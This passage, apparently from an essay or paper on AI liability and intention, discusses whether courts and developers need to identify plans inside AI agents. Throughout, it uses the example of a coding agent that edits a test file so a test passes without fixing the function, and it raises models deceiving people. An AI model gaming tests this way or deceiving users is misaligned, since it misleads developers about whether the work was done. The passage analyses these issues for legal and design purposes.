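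This is a strong argument for deciding liability without looking for a plan. If the coding agent's edit breaks a company's booking system, the court can ask whether the developer should have made test files read-only or required a person to approve changes to them. The answer doesn't depend on interpreting activations, and the developer can't avoid liability by pointing out that no one understands the network well.

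Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, reply that some conduct is wrong only because of the intention behind it. Competition law often prohibits actions meant to drive rivals out of business, and deception usually requires an intention to make someone believe something false. If courts refuse to identify intent in algorithms, they can't enforce such laws when algorithms cause the harm.

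Ayres and Balkin's presumption would allow courts to enforce these laws, but it would remove the distinction between error and deception that the law was supposed to draw. People foreseeably believe a confident false statement whether a model made it by mistake or to mislead them, so courts would presume intention in both cases. That may be acceptable when the only question is who should compensate the victim, but it is less so when a regulator wants to know whether a model deceives people.

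Ashton and Franklin also argue that intention doesn't require planning. They use a definition in which someone intends a result if they want it, believe an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. They apply this to "model-free" agents, which learn by trial and error without a built-in way to simulate the future. In their account, such agents only look up an action for the current situation. But the Sokoban network was model-free and represented routes many moves long, so the label doesn't reliably indicate that an agent doesn't plan. Ashton and Franklin are still right that an unplanned edit can be intentional.

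Developers need to know more than courts do. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. To make an agent obey a law against intentional deception, its designers need some way to tell its lies from its mistakes. The coding agent's developer also needs to know why it edited the test. If the cause was a habit, the developer should change the training that rewarded it. If the agent improvised the edit after the test failed, making the test file read-only may be enough. If it planned from the start to pass the test without fixing the function, it may find another way to cheat when the file is locked.
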